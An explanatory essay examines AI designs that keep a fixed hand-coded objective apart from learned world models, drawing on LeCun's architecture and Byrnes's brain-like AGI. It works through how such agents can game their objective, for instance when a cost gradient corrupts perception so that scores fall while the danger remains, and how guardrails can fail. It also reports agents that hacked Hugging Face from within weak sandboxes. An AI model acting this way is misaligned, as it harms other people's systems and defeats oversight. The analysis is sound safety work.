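# AI designs that keep a fixed objective module apart from a trainable world model

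## The parts of a planning agent and the case for keeping its objective apart

A planning agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting where each one would lead and scoring the predicted outcomes. Chess programs have searched over future moves in roughly this way since the 1960s. More ambitious designs apply the same idea to kitchens, roads and laboratories, where nobody can write down the rules in advance. In these designs, large trainable parts learn how the world works and how to act in it. A small part, called the fixed objective module, scores each situation as good or bad. Engineers write this module by hand and then leave it unchanged.

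Yann LeCun, the New York University computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed an architecture around a hard-wired "cost". Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects human-level AI to resemble the brain, with hand-coded drives steering a learned model. Working agents with some of the same parts, such as MuZero and Dreamer, come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a numerical score. In all of these designs, the objective scores the output of a learned model that keeps changing. The central question is whether a fixed objective's scores can keep their meaning as the model changes.

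### One decision, from camera to motor

A household robot might have to carry a pan of hot soup from the hob to the table while a toddler sits on the floor in between.

Cameras, joint sensors and a battery gauge produce a large volume of raw numbers. The encoder, a trainable network, compresses them into a much shorter list called the latent state, which the rest of the system uses to represent the situation. No single entry has to correspond to "toddler" or "soup", because the information is usually spread over many entries. The encoder also discards information. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes training the encoder to drop details that nobody could predict, much as the gas laws ignore the path of each molecule. An objective that reads the latent state can respond only to what the encoder has kept.

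Next comes the world model. LeCun defined it, in a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports, as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. In symbols, with *x* for the sensor data, *s* for a latent state and *a* for an action:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(x), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

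The world model predicts several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The toddler may stay put or crawl towards the table, so a good world model has to produce more than one possible future for the same actions.

Each imagined state then goes to the objective, which returns a single number. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this number reward and maximise it, while LeCun (2022) reverses the sign, calls it cost and minimises it. For a robot, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* suggests cost terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, high power consumption and low energy reserves. It also suggests terms that make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Code can read a battery's charge from a gauge, but there is no gauge for another person's pain, so the objective needs a concept detector, a learned classifier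 that picks out "a person is in pain" from the latent state. At least one input to the fixed objective therefore comes from a trained component.

The imagined future has to stop somewhere, say after three steps, and plenty can happen afterwards. A second trainable network, the critic (also called a value function), estimates the cost still to come. One common way to put the pieces together is to add up the immediate costs *C* over the *T* imagined steps and then add the critic's estimate *V* for the last state:

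$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) + V(s_T)$$

The planner is the procedure that searches for the action sequence with the lowest *F*. Suppose the straight route across the kitchen costs 1, 7 and 1, because at the second step the pan passes over the toddler's head, and the critic adds 1 for what follows. The total is 10. A detour round the counter costs 2 at each step, plus the same 1 from the critic, so 7. The planner picks the detour. Now put the toddler under a blanket, and suppose that the concept detector, trained on visible children, takes the heap for laundry. The 7 in the middle of the straight route drops to 1, the total drops to 4, and the robot carries boiling soup over a child. Nobody has touched the objective. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is how such a planner works.)

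The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of the chosen sequence, then takes in new sensor data and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes on the proposal, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say the main difference from the engineering tradition is that the model that predicts the future is learned. They also distinguish the design from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent typically has to act to find out its score. A known cost function lets the agent compute the score of an action it has only imagined, so it needs fewer real-world trials, which is a serious advantage for a robot holding hot soup. If all the parts are also differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost, the planner can use that calculation to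 adjust its actions and lower the cost, instead of trying sequences at random.

Planning is slow, though, and in LeCun's proposal the agent has only one world model, which can serve only one complex task at a time. The agent's last part is therefore a policy, a trainable network that maps a state directly to an action without search. After the robot has planned its way round the counter a few hundred times, a policy trained to reproduce those choices (a distilled policy) can choose the actions immediately, without using the world model or the objective.

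### Which parts learn, and from what

| Part | Job | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | turns sensor data into a latent state | prediction errors, usually together with the world model |
| World model | predicts the next state from a state and an action | the gap between the predicted and the observed state |
| Concept detector | picks out something such as human pain | labelled examples or another training signal |
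| Fixed objective module | scores a state | nothing, by design |
| Critic | estimates future cost | the scores that the objective later gives |
| Planner | searches over action sequences | usually nothing; it is a search procedure |
| Policy | maps a state straight to an action | the planner's choices, or the score itself |

The world model can learn without any notion of good and bad. It predicts what will happen, compares the prediction with what does happen, and adjusts, whether the event is a cup falling or a loaf rising. LeCun warns that the model's quality depends heavily on the variety of situations in its training data, which is one reason he gives for building curiosity into the hard-wired drives. The objective therefore still influences the world model, because it affects where the robot goes and what it looks at.

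The critic and the policy are closer to the objective because each contains a learned approximation of it. The critic predicts the objective's future output, and the policy copies actions that once scored well. A robot in daily use would rely on these two most of the time, since full planning takes a lot of computation. Fixing the objective therefore fixes only one of the components in the table, while the robot's behaviour depends on all of them.

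### The brain comparison

LeCun and Byrnes both use the brain as a guide. On Byrnes's account, which an essay in the magazine Asterisk sets out for general readers, the hypothalamus and brainstem hold a mostly innate set of drives and reflexes, such as liking food, disliking pain and ducking when something looms. The cortex, together with the hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts out able to do very little and learns a model of the world over a lifetime, guided by signals from the innate part. The drives evolved long before there were cars or physics exams, yet people learn to drive and take exams. This appeals to engineers because if a small, old, rigid set of circuits can steer a large learner through a world the circuits did not evolve for, perhaps a few pages of code can too.

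It is uncertain how well this picture fits the brain. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic, acknowledges that the innate circuits retain some plasticity and that neuroscientists are far from having validated the theory in its details. Whether the brain runs on reinforcement learning at all is "definitely controversial", according to a reply in the comments under *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short pitch by Byrnes, and depends on how broadly one defines the term. The two main proponents also disagree about which parts of the brain are hard-wired. LeCun likens his hard-wired cost to the amygdala, whereas Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, puts the amygdala among the parts that learn from scratch, which by his count make up more than 90 per cent of the brain. The comparison is best taken as the source of the idea,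 since it does not establish that the idea works in silicon, and many people with normal hypothalami have characters nobody would want to copy.

### Where language models keep their values

Large language models are built differently. Developers first train a network to predict text, and in doing so it learns about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and moral philosophy. Then they correct its behavior. LeCun describes the usual procedure in his conversation with Manyika: the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the parameters (the weights) so that the good ones score higher and the bad ones lower. These weights belong to the same network that learned the chemistry. The model's capabilities and tendencies are therefore stored in the same numbers, and no one can find a separate line of code that makes it refuse to help a poisoner.

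The contrast is not sharp. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network choose among them. LeCun no longer counts these as pure language models, but the second network learns how to judge answers rather than using a hand-written score. A commenter on Byrnes's pitch notes that developers now also write values into specifications or a "constitution", which another language model interprets to produce the training signal. Such a document is separate from the weights, but it is used during training, and only the weights run afterward.

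The leading deployed systems of 2026 are of this kind. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on large language models, with multi-step reasoning, reinforcement learning and external tools added. Designs with a separate objective are mostly proposals or narrow agents. According to Asterisk, planning with a learned model has found uses in games and robotics. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which first presented LeCun's architecture, listed as open questions how to train the critic, how to build the module that configures the others for each task, and how to use the memory. LeCun's company AMI Labs has since raised $1.03 billion, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the project "starts with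 fundamental research" and will not release a product in three months.

LeCun's recent published work fits that description. Infobae reports a November 2026 preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku on a world model that estimates what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, such as where a boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same unknown current. In four physics simulators, the method raised the share of variation in such outcomes that the model accounts for from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. This improves the world model, in simulation, but doesn't change the objective. A product can also be called a "world model" without including the rest of the design. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates, reconstructs and simulates scenes from text, images and video. A planner could use such a simulator, but would still need an objective to determine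 which scenes to aim for.

LeCun thinks the industry is pursuing the wrong approach. In a talk at Brown, he said that almost none of today's "agentic" systems can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that this might be dangerous. He is also raising money for the alternative, and his view is contested. According to the Asterisk essay, many researchers expect that large enough language models will make good predictions without an explicit world model. If they are right, the separated designs may remain niche. The problems with these designs would still be worth understanding, because people with a lot of money are trying to build them.

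### What separation is supposed to buy

LeCun begins his case by comparing programming an agent's response to each condition with writing an objective and letting the agent find behaviour that satisfies it. He argues that the objective is much easier to write and also holds up better, since a programmed response fails when conditions change, while an agent with an objective can look for another route. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) goes further on safety, calling for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". Advocates support this position by claiming three benefits for keeping the objective apart.

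One reason to keep the objective separate is that people can inspect it. Byrnes describes reward functions as a tiny part of an agent's source code with a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing. A person can read a page of code and argue about whether the penalty for heat should outweigh the penalty for a flat battery, which nobody can do by reading a billion weights. But Byrnes thinks that no one yet knows what the reward function should contain, and that a powerful agent with the wrong one would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

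Another reason is that a separate objective is easy to replace. In Byrnes's example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, gets better and better at winning Othello when it is rewarded for winning. Swapping the plus and minus signs takes seconds, and training then makes it better and better at losing, which is a different game. In an agent with a learned world model, the hope is to also keep what the agent has learned about the world, because knowledge of how pans, floors and toddlers behave does not depend on what the agent is for. An owner could then move the robot from cooking to nursing by changing the objective. LeCun's single world model, which all tasks share, relies on this. Only the world model carries over, though. The critic and the policy learned under the old score and would need fresh training under the new one, as AlphaZero does in Byrnes's example.

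The most direct safety benefit of a separate objective is that later training can't change it. In a language model, any later round of training can shift values along with knowledge, since both occupy the same weights. LeCun wants the hard-wired cost closed to both learning and outside modification to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". This matters more for the agents he and Byrnes have in mind than for today's products. The Asterisk essay notes that current systems stop acquiring knowledge once training ends, whereas Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning as long as it runs. After ten years of learning, the robot's objective would be exactly as its engineers wrote it, but the encoder and concept detectors that supply its inputs might have changed many times.

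## LeCun's architecture: a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic

LeCun calls *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* a position paper. He writes that almost all of its ideas came from other people in some form. His contribution is a way of fitting them together, and he expects that making the result work will take many years. The paper is best read as a description of how the system's modules connect. It deserves a close reading because LeCun's later claims about safety rest mostly on one module, the intrinsic cost, and depend heavily on which other modules feed into it.

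### Six modules

Two of the six modules, perception and the world model, do the jobs of the kitchen robot's encoder and predictor. The actor contains the planner and the policy, and sends the chosen action to the motors. A short-term memory stores past, present and imagined states together with their costs. The cost module returns a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort.

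The configurator takes input from all the other modules and adjusts them for the task at hand. It can prime perception to extract some information and ignore the rest, adapt the world model to the situation, and set the priorities of the cost module. LeCun admits he understands this module least. In particular, he leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

LeCun's cost module consists of the intrinsic cost, which is his fixed objective module, and the trainable critic. He compares the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome. The intrinsic cost makes touching a hot hob hurt, and the critic makes the agent wary of approaching it.

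To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, and reduces the squared gap between that record and the critic's prediction:

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

The memory may also hold states that the agent only imagined while planning. An error in the world model can therefore enter the critic's training data with a correct-looking score from the unaltered objective.

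### The planning loop

LeCun borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, the fast kind, the policy turns the current state directly into an action, and the cost module merely records how things stand. Mode-2 is the slow kind, and LeCun breaks it into seven steps:

1. **Perception.** The encoder turns the sensor data into a state *s*[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
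2. **Action proposal.** The actor proposes a first sequence of actions, *a*[0] to *a*[T].
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts one or several likely sequences of states that would follow.
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. **Planning.** The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total, usually by following gradients back through the world model to the actions. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
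6. **Acting.** The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.
7. **Memory.** The agent stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

The loop is again model-predictive control, but LeCun adds that the agent learns its cost function as well as its world model. This is true of the total cost because it includes the trainable critic, although the intrinsic cost is immutable.

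The seven steps describe a simple case with one future and one time scale. The world model represents unknowns, such as the toddler's next move, with an extra variable that the planner can set to different values. If there are *k* possibilities at each of *t* steps, there are *k*ᵗ futures. Three possibilities over ten steps give 59,049, so the planner has to prune. It can then minimise the average cost of the remaining futures, or combine the average with the variance to avoid risky plans. Both choices affect safety, because the fixed cost of scalding a child counts only in futures that remain after pruning, and in a plain average a scald with a one-in-a-thousand chance adds only a thousandth of its cost.

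Long plans also need several levels of detail. In LeCun's example, a commuter plans to drive to the station and catch a train, then breaks the drive into leaving the house and starting the car, and eventually into muscle movements. The upper levels can predict further ahead because their states omit details that are unpredictable at that range. The overall objective is computed from one of these upper states, while the costs at lower levels measure whether those levels have met the conditions set from above. LeCun does not specify the level at which the hard-wired terms would apply. A penalty for carrying soup over somebody's head, for example, can only work at a level where the state still includes the soup and the head.

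### Inside the cost module

The paper gives the cost of a state as the sum of the two halves, and each half as a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

Each *IC*ᵢ is one hard-wired drive, each *TC*ⱼ is one trained term, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are their weights. Here the critic's terms apply at every step of a plan, not only at the end as in the earlier kitchen calculation. One reason is that LeCun's critic also includes learned costs for subgoals, such as getting a nut onto its screw.

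LeCun gives a long and rather mixed list of candidate terms for the intrinsic cost. Besides the bodily and social terms already mentioned, he suggests rewarding a legged robot for standing up, and any agent for affecting the world, meeting new situations, receiving praise and perceiving joy in people nearby. The cost would rise when the agent is near fire or wields a dangerous tool. It helps to sort these terms by what a programmer would need to compute them.

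| Proposed drive | What the code would need |
|---|---|
| Avoid overloads, heat, electrical hazards and an empty battery | readings from gauges |
| Stand upright | joint angles and a tilt sensor |
| Seek new situations | the world model's prediction errors, or a record of past states |
| Have an effect on the world | a comparison of predicted states with and without the action |
| Enjoy company, praise and other people's joy; dislike their pain | concept detectors for people and their feelings |
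| Avoid wielding dangerous tools | a concept detector for tools and their uses |

Most of the terms that would protect other people need a learned detector. Even the battery reading in the top row passes through a trained network, because the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes its input from perception or the world model. Engineers could wire the gauge directly to the intrinsic cost, but the gauge can only measure the present charge. To avoid a plan that ends with a flat battery, the planner depends on the world model's prediction of the future charge.

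LeCun justifies making the intrinsic cost immutable in one sentence, the warning about collapse and drift mentioned earlier. The danger can be reconstructed from the agent's aim of lowering its cost. If the same process could adjust the cost function, the quickest way to remove all discomfort would be to make the function return zero for everything, including dangers such as a kitchen fire. Immutability prevents this. It doesn't settle whether hunger, pain and curiosity are good drives to fix in a powerful agent, and critics argue that they favour seeking power.

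### How the weights can reverse a choice

The terms *IC*ᵢ never change, but the configurator sets their weights so that the agent can focus on different things at different times. Suppose the kitchen robot has only two hard-wired terms, one for danger to people and one for energy use, and compares the same two routes. The figures, again invented, are totals over each route.

| | Straight route | Detour |
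|---|---|---|
| Danger to people, *IC*₁ | 3 | 1 |
| Energy use, *IC*₂ | 2 | 6 |
| Total with *u*₁ = 1, *u*₂ = 1 | **5** | 7 |
| Total with *u*₁ = 3, *u*₂ = 1 | 11 | **9** |

With equal weights, the robot carries the soup straight past the toddler. With a heavier weight on danger, it can take the detour instead, although the code for both cost terms is unchanged. The detour wins when 2*u*₁ is greater than 4*u*₂, that is, when the weight on danger is more than twice the weight on energy. Fixing the danger weight at 3 would therefore not guarantee the detour. If the configurator also raised the energy weight to 3, for example because the battery was low, the straight route would total 15 and the detour 21, so the robot would go straight again.

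A learned subgoal can have the same effect. With the safer weights, 3 and 1, we can add a trained term for lukewarm soup that equals 0 on the straight route and 4 on the detour. Once its weight *v* exceeds 0.5, the straight route has the lower total cost. The sum puts hard-wired drives and trained preferences on the same scale, so one can offset the other.

LeCun saw part of this problem. He warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He therefore suggests simple weights for the intrinsic cost and more flexible adjustments for the critic. But two simple weights were enough to produce the reversal in the table. Engineers could fix every *u*ᵢ or keep it within a narrow range, and cap the total contribution of the trained terms. This would make the system less flexible. For example,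 a robot that can never lower the weight on avoiding heat will have trouble taking a tray out of the oven.

The configurator can also change the input to the cost module. LeCun points out that only a small part of what an agent perceives matters for a given task, so in his design the configurator primes perception to extract that part. If the task is carrying soup to a table, perception might leave a toddler out of the state because she has no obvious bearing on the task. The danger term would then return a low cost whatever its weight. A sensible implementation would exempt the information the safety terms need from this filtering, but its designers would first have to list that information.

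### Letting the cost train perception

LeCun makes every module differentiable, including the cost module, so the gradient of the cost can pass back through the world model, the actor and perception, and be used "for planning, reasoning, and learning". This is harmless during planning, because the planner uses the gradient only to improve the actions and leaves the networks unchanged. During learning, the gradient would change the networks themselves.

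A one-number encoder is enough to show the trouble. Let *x* be the true temperature of the robot's arm on some scale, let the encoder report *s* = *wx*, and let the intrinsic cost be *s*². The arm is hot, *x* = 1, and training starts from an accurate encoder with *w* = 1. Gradient descent lowers the cost by adjusting *w*:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial w}(wx)^2 = w\,(1 - 2\eta x^2)$$

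With a step size η of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 0.8. After ten updates, *w* has fallen to about 0.11 and the cost from 1 to about 0.01. The arm is as hot as before and the intrinsic cost function is unchanged. Training has lowered the score by changing the report, which is an easy way to lower it.

A defender of the design can reply that LeCun never proposes to train the encoder on cost alone. He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which one encoder represents the present, another represents what comes next, and a predictor estimates the second representation from the first. Training makes the representations predictable but must also keep them informative, since an encoder that returned the same numbers for everything would be perfectly predictable and useless. VICReg, one of the methods LeCun favours, would stop *w* from shrinking to zero because it keeps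 each entry of the representation varying by at least a set amount and discourages entries from repeating one another.

But these criteria protect only the amount of information in the state, and the intrinsic cost also depends on where that information is stored. Suppose the first entry of the state holds the arm's temperature, the second holds the noise level of the room, and the cost reads the first. If the encoder swaps the two, no information is lost, and the predictor can do equally well once it has adjusted to the new order. The hard-wired cost, however, now treats the noise level as a temperature, so in a quiet kitchen it gives a low score even when the arm is on a hot hob. Since the prediction criteria don't favour either order, even a weak gradient from the cost could lead the encoder to make the swap. In a real network, the change would be a gradual mixing of hundreds of entries,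 which is much harder to spot.

The same gradient would bias the world model towards overly favourable predictions, such as the toddler always crawling out of the way. The agent can correct this bias by comparing each prediction with the state it later observes, but the correction depends on how accurately the encoder represents that state.

The remedy is simple to state. Write θ for the weights of perception and the world model, *L* for the prediction and information criteria, and λ for the influence of the cost:

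$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \left[ L(\theta) + \lambda\, C(s_\theta) \right]$$

Blocking the gradient means setting λ to zero. In practice, programmers mark the state as a constant when they compute the cost's contribution to training. The agent loses none of its ability to plan, because the planner can still follow gradients through the world model to the actions, and that calculation doesn't change θ. LeCun's training recipe for the world model already works without a cost term. His architecture permits cost-driven learning in perception, but a careful builder could leave it out.

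If perception is trained without any signal from the cost, it may discard details that the cost needs. LeCun offers a partial solution in another context, where he proposes adding small output networks that must predict variables known to matter for the task. If engineers train such an output against real thermometer readings, its error is lowest when the reported temperature is right, so its gradient keeps perception accurate. The cost is lowest when the reported temperature is low, so its gradient corrupts perception by pushing it to report low temperatures whether or not they are right.

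Blocking gradients also doesn't prevent accidental change, because ordinary prediction training can rearrange the state without any pressure from the cost. This problem came up in the comments under Byrnes's critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost takes its input from learned latent variables rather than raw sensor data. Byrnes replied that those variables keep changing as the agent learns, while the module that takes them as input is supposed to be immutable. He said he was confused about how this was meant to work, and LeCun's paper does not explain it.

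### From drives to guardrails

In the 2022 paper, guardrails appear in passing, as some of the terms in a long sum. They became more prominent when LeCun began presenting the architecture to wider audiences as "objective-driven AI". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, copies the closing slides of his MIT talk and reports his claim that the design will make AI safe and steerable. LeCun (2024) used the same two adjectives in the subtitle of his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a Paris talk from his time at Meta in which he repeated the claim of safety by design.

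LeCun gave his most specific account in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, argued that developers should build empathy and submission into the core of AI systems. Telecomlive's *Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun agrees with 'Godfather of AI'* (2025) reported that LeCun agreed. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes a LinkedIn post in which he called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. He wanted to hard-wire AI systems so that they could only act towards objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simple ones beneath them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives two of his examples, which are not running people over and not swinging an arm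 around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

This promises more than the paper did. Empathy was on the 2022 list, but submission was not; the nearest thing there was a liking for praise, which a flatterer has too. "Subject to" also has a standard meaning in optimisation. It introduces a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy, whatever else the plan achieves:

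$$\min_{a} \sum_{t} C_{\text{task}}(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_k(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } t$$

Here each *G*ₖ is one guardrail. If the kitchen robot had to keep a route's danger at or below 2, the straight route, with a danger of 3, would be ruled out however heavily energy or lukewarm soup were weighted. This is an improvement on the weighted sum. LeCun does not commit to this formula in his post, but his claim is strongest if read this way.

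Sometimes every available plan breaks a constraint, and engineers have to decide what the robot should do in that case, for example when it is holding a pan of boiling soup. "Don't run people over" is a simple sentence, but *G*ₖ is still computed from a predicted state, which may represent the toddler under the blanket as laundry. Submission is even harder to specify, because the code would have to determine who is giving an order, what the person means and whether someone else has a better right to command. The word "only" also doesn't fit Mode-1, where a policy compiled from earlier plans selects actions without evaluating the cost.

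In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, inside badly designed sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them). If he is right, these agents pursued their objective faithfully and still broke into another company's systems. An objective-driven agent would then need guardrails to prevent this, and somebody would have had to foresee the break-in and write a condition that excluded it.

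LeCun's company, AMI Labs, makes the same broad promise. It advertises "controllable and safe" systems that plan their actions subject to safety guardrails, but its website describes no mechanism. In Singapore EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, LeCun calls the approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models, and the qualifier "in a way" seems about right.

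### The planners that exist

Researchers have built the middle of LeCun's diagram: encoders, world models that predict in latent space, and planners that search through those predictions. Two systems show what such planners use as a cost function.

DINO-WM, which Gaoyue Zhou, Hengkai Pan, LeCun and Lerrel Pinto presented in 2024, uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, which stays frozen while a predictor is trained on recorded sequences of actions and images. To set a task, a user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the ones whose predicted outcomes are closest to the picture, samples new sequences around those, and repeats. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, DINO-WM succeeded in about 90 per cent of trials.

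Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) applied the same idea to real robot arms. Meta's researchers trained its encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that takes actions into account. They ran the system on arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data there. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else. The user had to break that task into stages and supply a goal image for each, work that LeCun's diagram assigns to the configurator.

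In both systems the cost is a distance between two latent states, the predicted one at the end of the plan and the encoded goal picture:

$$F = \left\lVert \hat{s}_T - \mathrm{Enc}(x_{\text{goal}}) \right\rVert$$

DINO-WM squares the differences between entries, and V-JEPA 2-AC adds up their absolute values. The cost has no other terms, and neither system has hard-wired drives, a critic, weights for a configurator to set, or a guardrail. The formula is fixed, but the user's picture supplies the goal and the encoder determines what counts as close to it.

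A goal picture is a poor way to express most of what LeCun wants from a guardrail, though this hardly matters for a robot arm and a cup on a bench. The picture shows only where things should end up, so a photograph of soup on the table does not make the planner avoid a toddler on the way. It also includes details that nobody meant as instructions. If the floor in the photograph is empty, a child sitting there counts as a difference from the goal, and the planner will score a future without her as slightly better.

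These results are good evidence that planning in a learned latent space works for short tasks. They offer almost no evidence about a fixed objective under a changing model, because both teams froze the encoder. Freezing it blocks the corrupting gradient and prevents accidental rearrangement of the latent space, so the distance keeps its meaning. But a frozen encoder also learns nothing new while the agent is in use, whereas LeCun proposes agents that keep learning about the world.

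Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) values AMI Labs, which grew out of a project inside Meta, at $3.5 billion and lists industrial process control, robotics and health care among its intended uses. LeCun plans to spend the rest of 2026 refining the model and hopes to deploy it in 2027, at first in industrial settings, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, which relays a BBC report. Industry is a sensible place to start with hard-wired guardrails. In a chemical plant, gauges measure many of the conditions that matter, such as pressure, temperature and flow rate, so the world model can check its predictions against the readings a few minutes later.

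## Byrnes's brain-like AGI: a hand-coded steering system over a learned model

LeCun's paper does not explain how an immutable cost can keep taking its input from learned variables that change. Byrnes studies the same problem in the brain. People keep disliking pain and liking food through decades of learning, so the brain must have evolved some way to connect fixed circuits to a changing model. Byrnes proposes that a layer of trained predictors sits between the two and that the fixed circuits keep correcting it.

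Byrnes describes this design in a series of posts on brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the same principles as a human brain. He revised the series substantially in January 2026, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the main changes. Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could be more or less.

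### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes sorts parts of the brain by whether they start out useless to the animal and become useful only through what they learn. A neural network with random weights meets this criterion, and so does a blank flash drive. In his view, so do the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up roughly another 10 per cent. These parts form the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem is most of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it works from birth.

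The parts of the brain that learn from scratch still get their learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates from the genome, much as a neural network gets them from its programmer. The steering subsystem can also change with experience. A circuit in the mouse hypothalamus works like a counter, making the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned with one another, even in animals that wear prism glasses. Byrnes treats these changing values as ordinary variables in a hard-wired program because there are only a few of them (he guesses about eight for the three maps).

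Researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes thinks it does, but is not really sure whether his view is mainstream. He says evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. Others hold that evolution "pretrains" the cortex, so that it can do useful things from the start. Byrnes counts many computational neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, on his side, as well as George Ellis and Mark Solms, whose 2017 book draws nearly the same boundary. Infant behaviour is hard to use as evidence because even a three-month-old has had some four million waking seconds in which to learn. A reader commenting on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* doubted that the brainstem and hypothalamus alone could get a newborn opossum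 into its mother's pouch and onto a teat. Byrnes pointed to infant rats that still seemed to suckle normally after researchers had removed their cortex, though he calls this suggestive rather than definitive. His division of the brain also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, which puts a lizard brain under a newer thinking layer. Byrnes agrees that this theory is rubbish and says that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both his subsystems.

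Much of this argument doesn't affect engineers, who can start a network from random weights regardless of what evolution did. Byrnes also says that a partly pre-wired cortex would change little in his account, because what any particular learned neuron comes to represent would still be unpredictable from the genome. His interface has to overcome that difficulty.

### Why the hard-wired part needs its own senses

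A mouse runs when a dark blob grows in the upper part of its view, since the blob is often a bird. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* uses this reflex to explain why animals process vision in both the cortex and the brainstem. The cortex learns whatever patterns turn up in the mouse's surroundings. It may not learn to recognize growing blobs, and even if it does, the neurons that represent them aren't fixed in advance, so the genome can't wire the running circuit to them. The genome instead encodes a separate, crude blob detector in the brainstem and connects the circuit to that.

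Detectors of this kind can cover heights, screams, pain and the taste of food, but not debts, grades or soy sauce, which a genome could not specify in advance. Yet people lie awake over debts with their hearts pounding, so innate reactions must have some connection to learned concepts. Since the genome cannot specify that connection either, Byrnes proposes that the brain learns it, starting from the learned concepts.

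### From a flinch to a thought assessor

Byrnes's basic component is the short-term predictor. Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later is hit in the face by a ball. Before long the golfer flinches at the shout. The circuit behind this has a supervisor (the hard-wired signal of a blow to the face), context (any other signals in the brain that might help predict the blow), and an output (the flinch). In the simplest version, the circuit tracks which context signals tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and strengthens their connections to the output.

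The context can include learned concepts such as "I am playing golf". Nobody has to find the golf neurons, because learning picks out whichever signals predict the blow. Supervised learning is also faster than reinforcement learning, because the supervisory signal gives the correct output and not just the fact that something went wrong.

A thought assessor is a predictor of this kind, attached to the learned model and trained on one innate variable, such as pain, goosebumps, the stress hormone cortisol or an imminent taste of salt. Byrnes supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, and he calls their combined output a scorecard. The scorecard has the same entries in every human brain, even though people's thoughts differ, so hard-wired circuits can use it without access to what a thought is about. One entry is a guess at *valence*, how good or bad the thought is overall, and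 the assessor that produces it serves as a critic.

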